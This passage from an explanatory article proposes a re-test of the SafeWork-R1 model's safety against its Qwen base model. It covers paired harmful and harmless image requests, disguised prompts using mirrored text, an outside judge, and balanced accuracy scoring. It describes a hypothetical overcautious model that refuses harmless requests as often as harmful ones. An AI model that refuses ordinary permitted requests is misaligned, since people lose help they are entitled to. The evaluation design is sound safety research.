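The laboratory has published far more about safety than most Chinese developers do. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent but not Shanghai AI Lab. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those 31 models had results available by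 launch. The companies may have run other tests in private.

A shared outside test would also avoid some of the problems that arise when developers judge their own models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines five evaluations and covers 56 models. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis runs open models itself, without added safety filters. The text of the launch article doesn't mention any SafeWork-R1 model, but it doesn't list all 56 models.

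Including SafeWork-R1 in the index would show how well it refuses under the same conditions as its competitors. It would show less about the model's main strength in Ma and colleagues' test, because the index is designed to exclude harms that depend heavily on context.

### A feasible re-test

A small university group could start with the 7B sister model and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then repeat the test on the 72B pair if it had the hardware. It could use 500 harmful requests with images and 500 harmless requests that resemble them. For example, two users might each send an image of the same padlocked shed, one saying they have lost the key and the other mentioning that the neighbours are away. Some requests of each kind should also be disguised, for example with mirrored text, to test whether a model detects danger or just refuses anything strange.

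The prompts should be newer than the model. One possible source is *MME-Safety* (September 2026), a benchmark that scores reasoning traces separately from answers. Separate scores matter for SafeWork-R1 because anyone who runs it can see its traces. On this benchmark, the smallest reasoning version of Qwen3-VL had a harmful rate of 26.4% in its traces and 19.8% in its answers.

Both models need the same instructions and the same length limit. The sample code on the *SafeWork-R1* model card allows 8,192 tokens, which should leave room for a full trace. The judge should come from outside the Qwen family, since the laboratory built its safety verifier from a Qwen model. The judge should also be able to process the pictures, which gpt-oss-20b can't. People should also label a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them.

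The choice of score matters as well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its usual score is F1, and if a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this useless strategy scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of item, is only 0.5. The table uses invented results, in per cent, to show how balanced accuracy would work in the re-test.

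| Result | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 96 | 78 |
| Sister model, if it tells them apart | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Sister model, if it is overcautious | 90 | 60 | 75 |

The last two rows have the same safety score, but only the first of them improves on the base model. With 500 requests of each kind, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference of more than about six points in either success rate.

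The group could also run the laboratory's safety verifier on the same answers and compare its verdicts with the human labels. If the verifier missed a larger share of SafeWork-R1's harmful answers than of the base model's, the gain the laboratory reported from its attack tests would probably be overstated.
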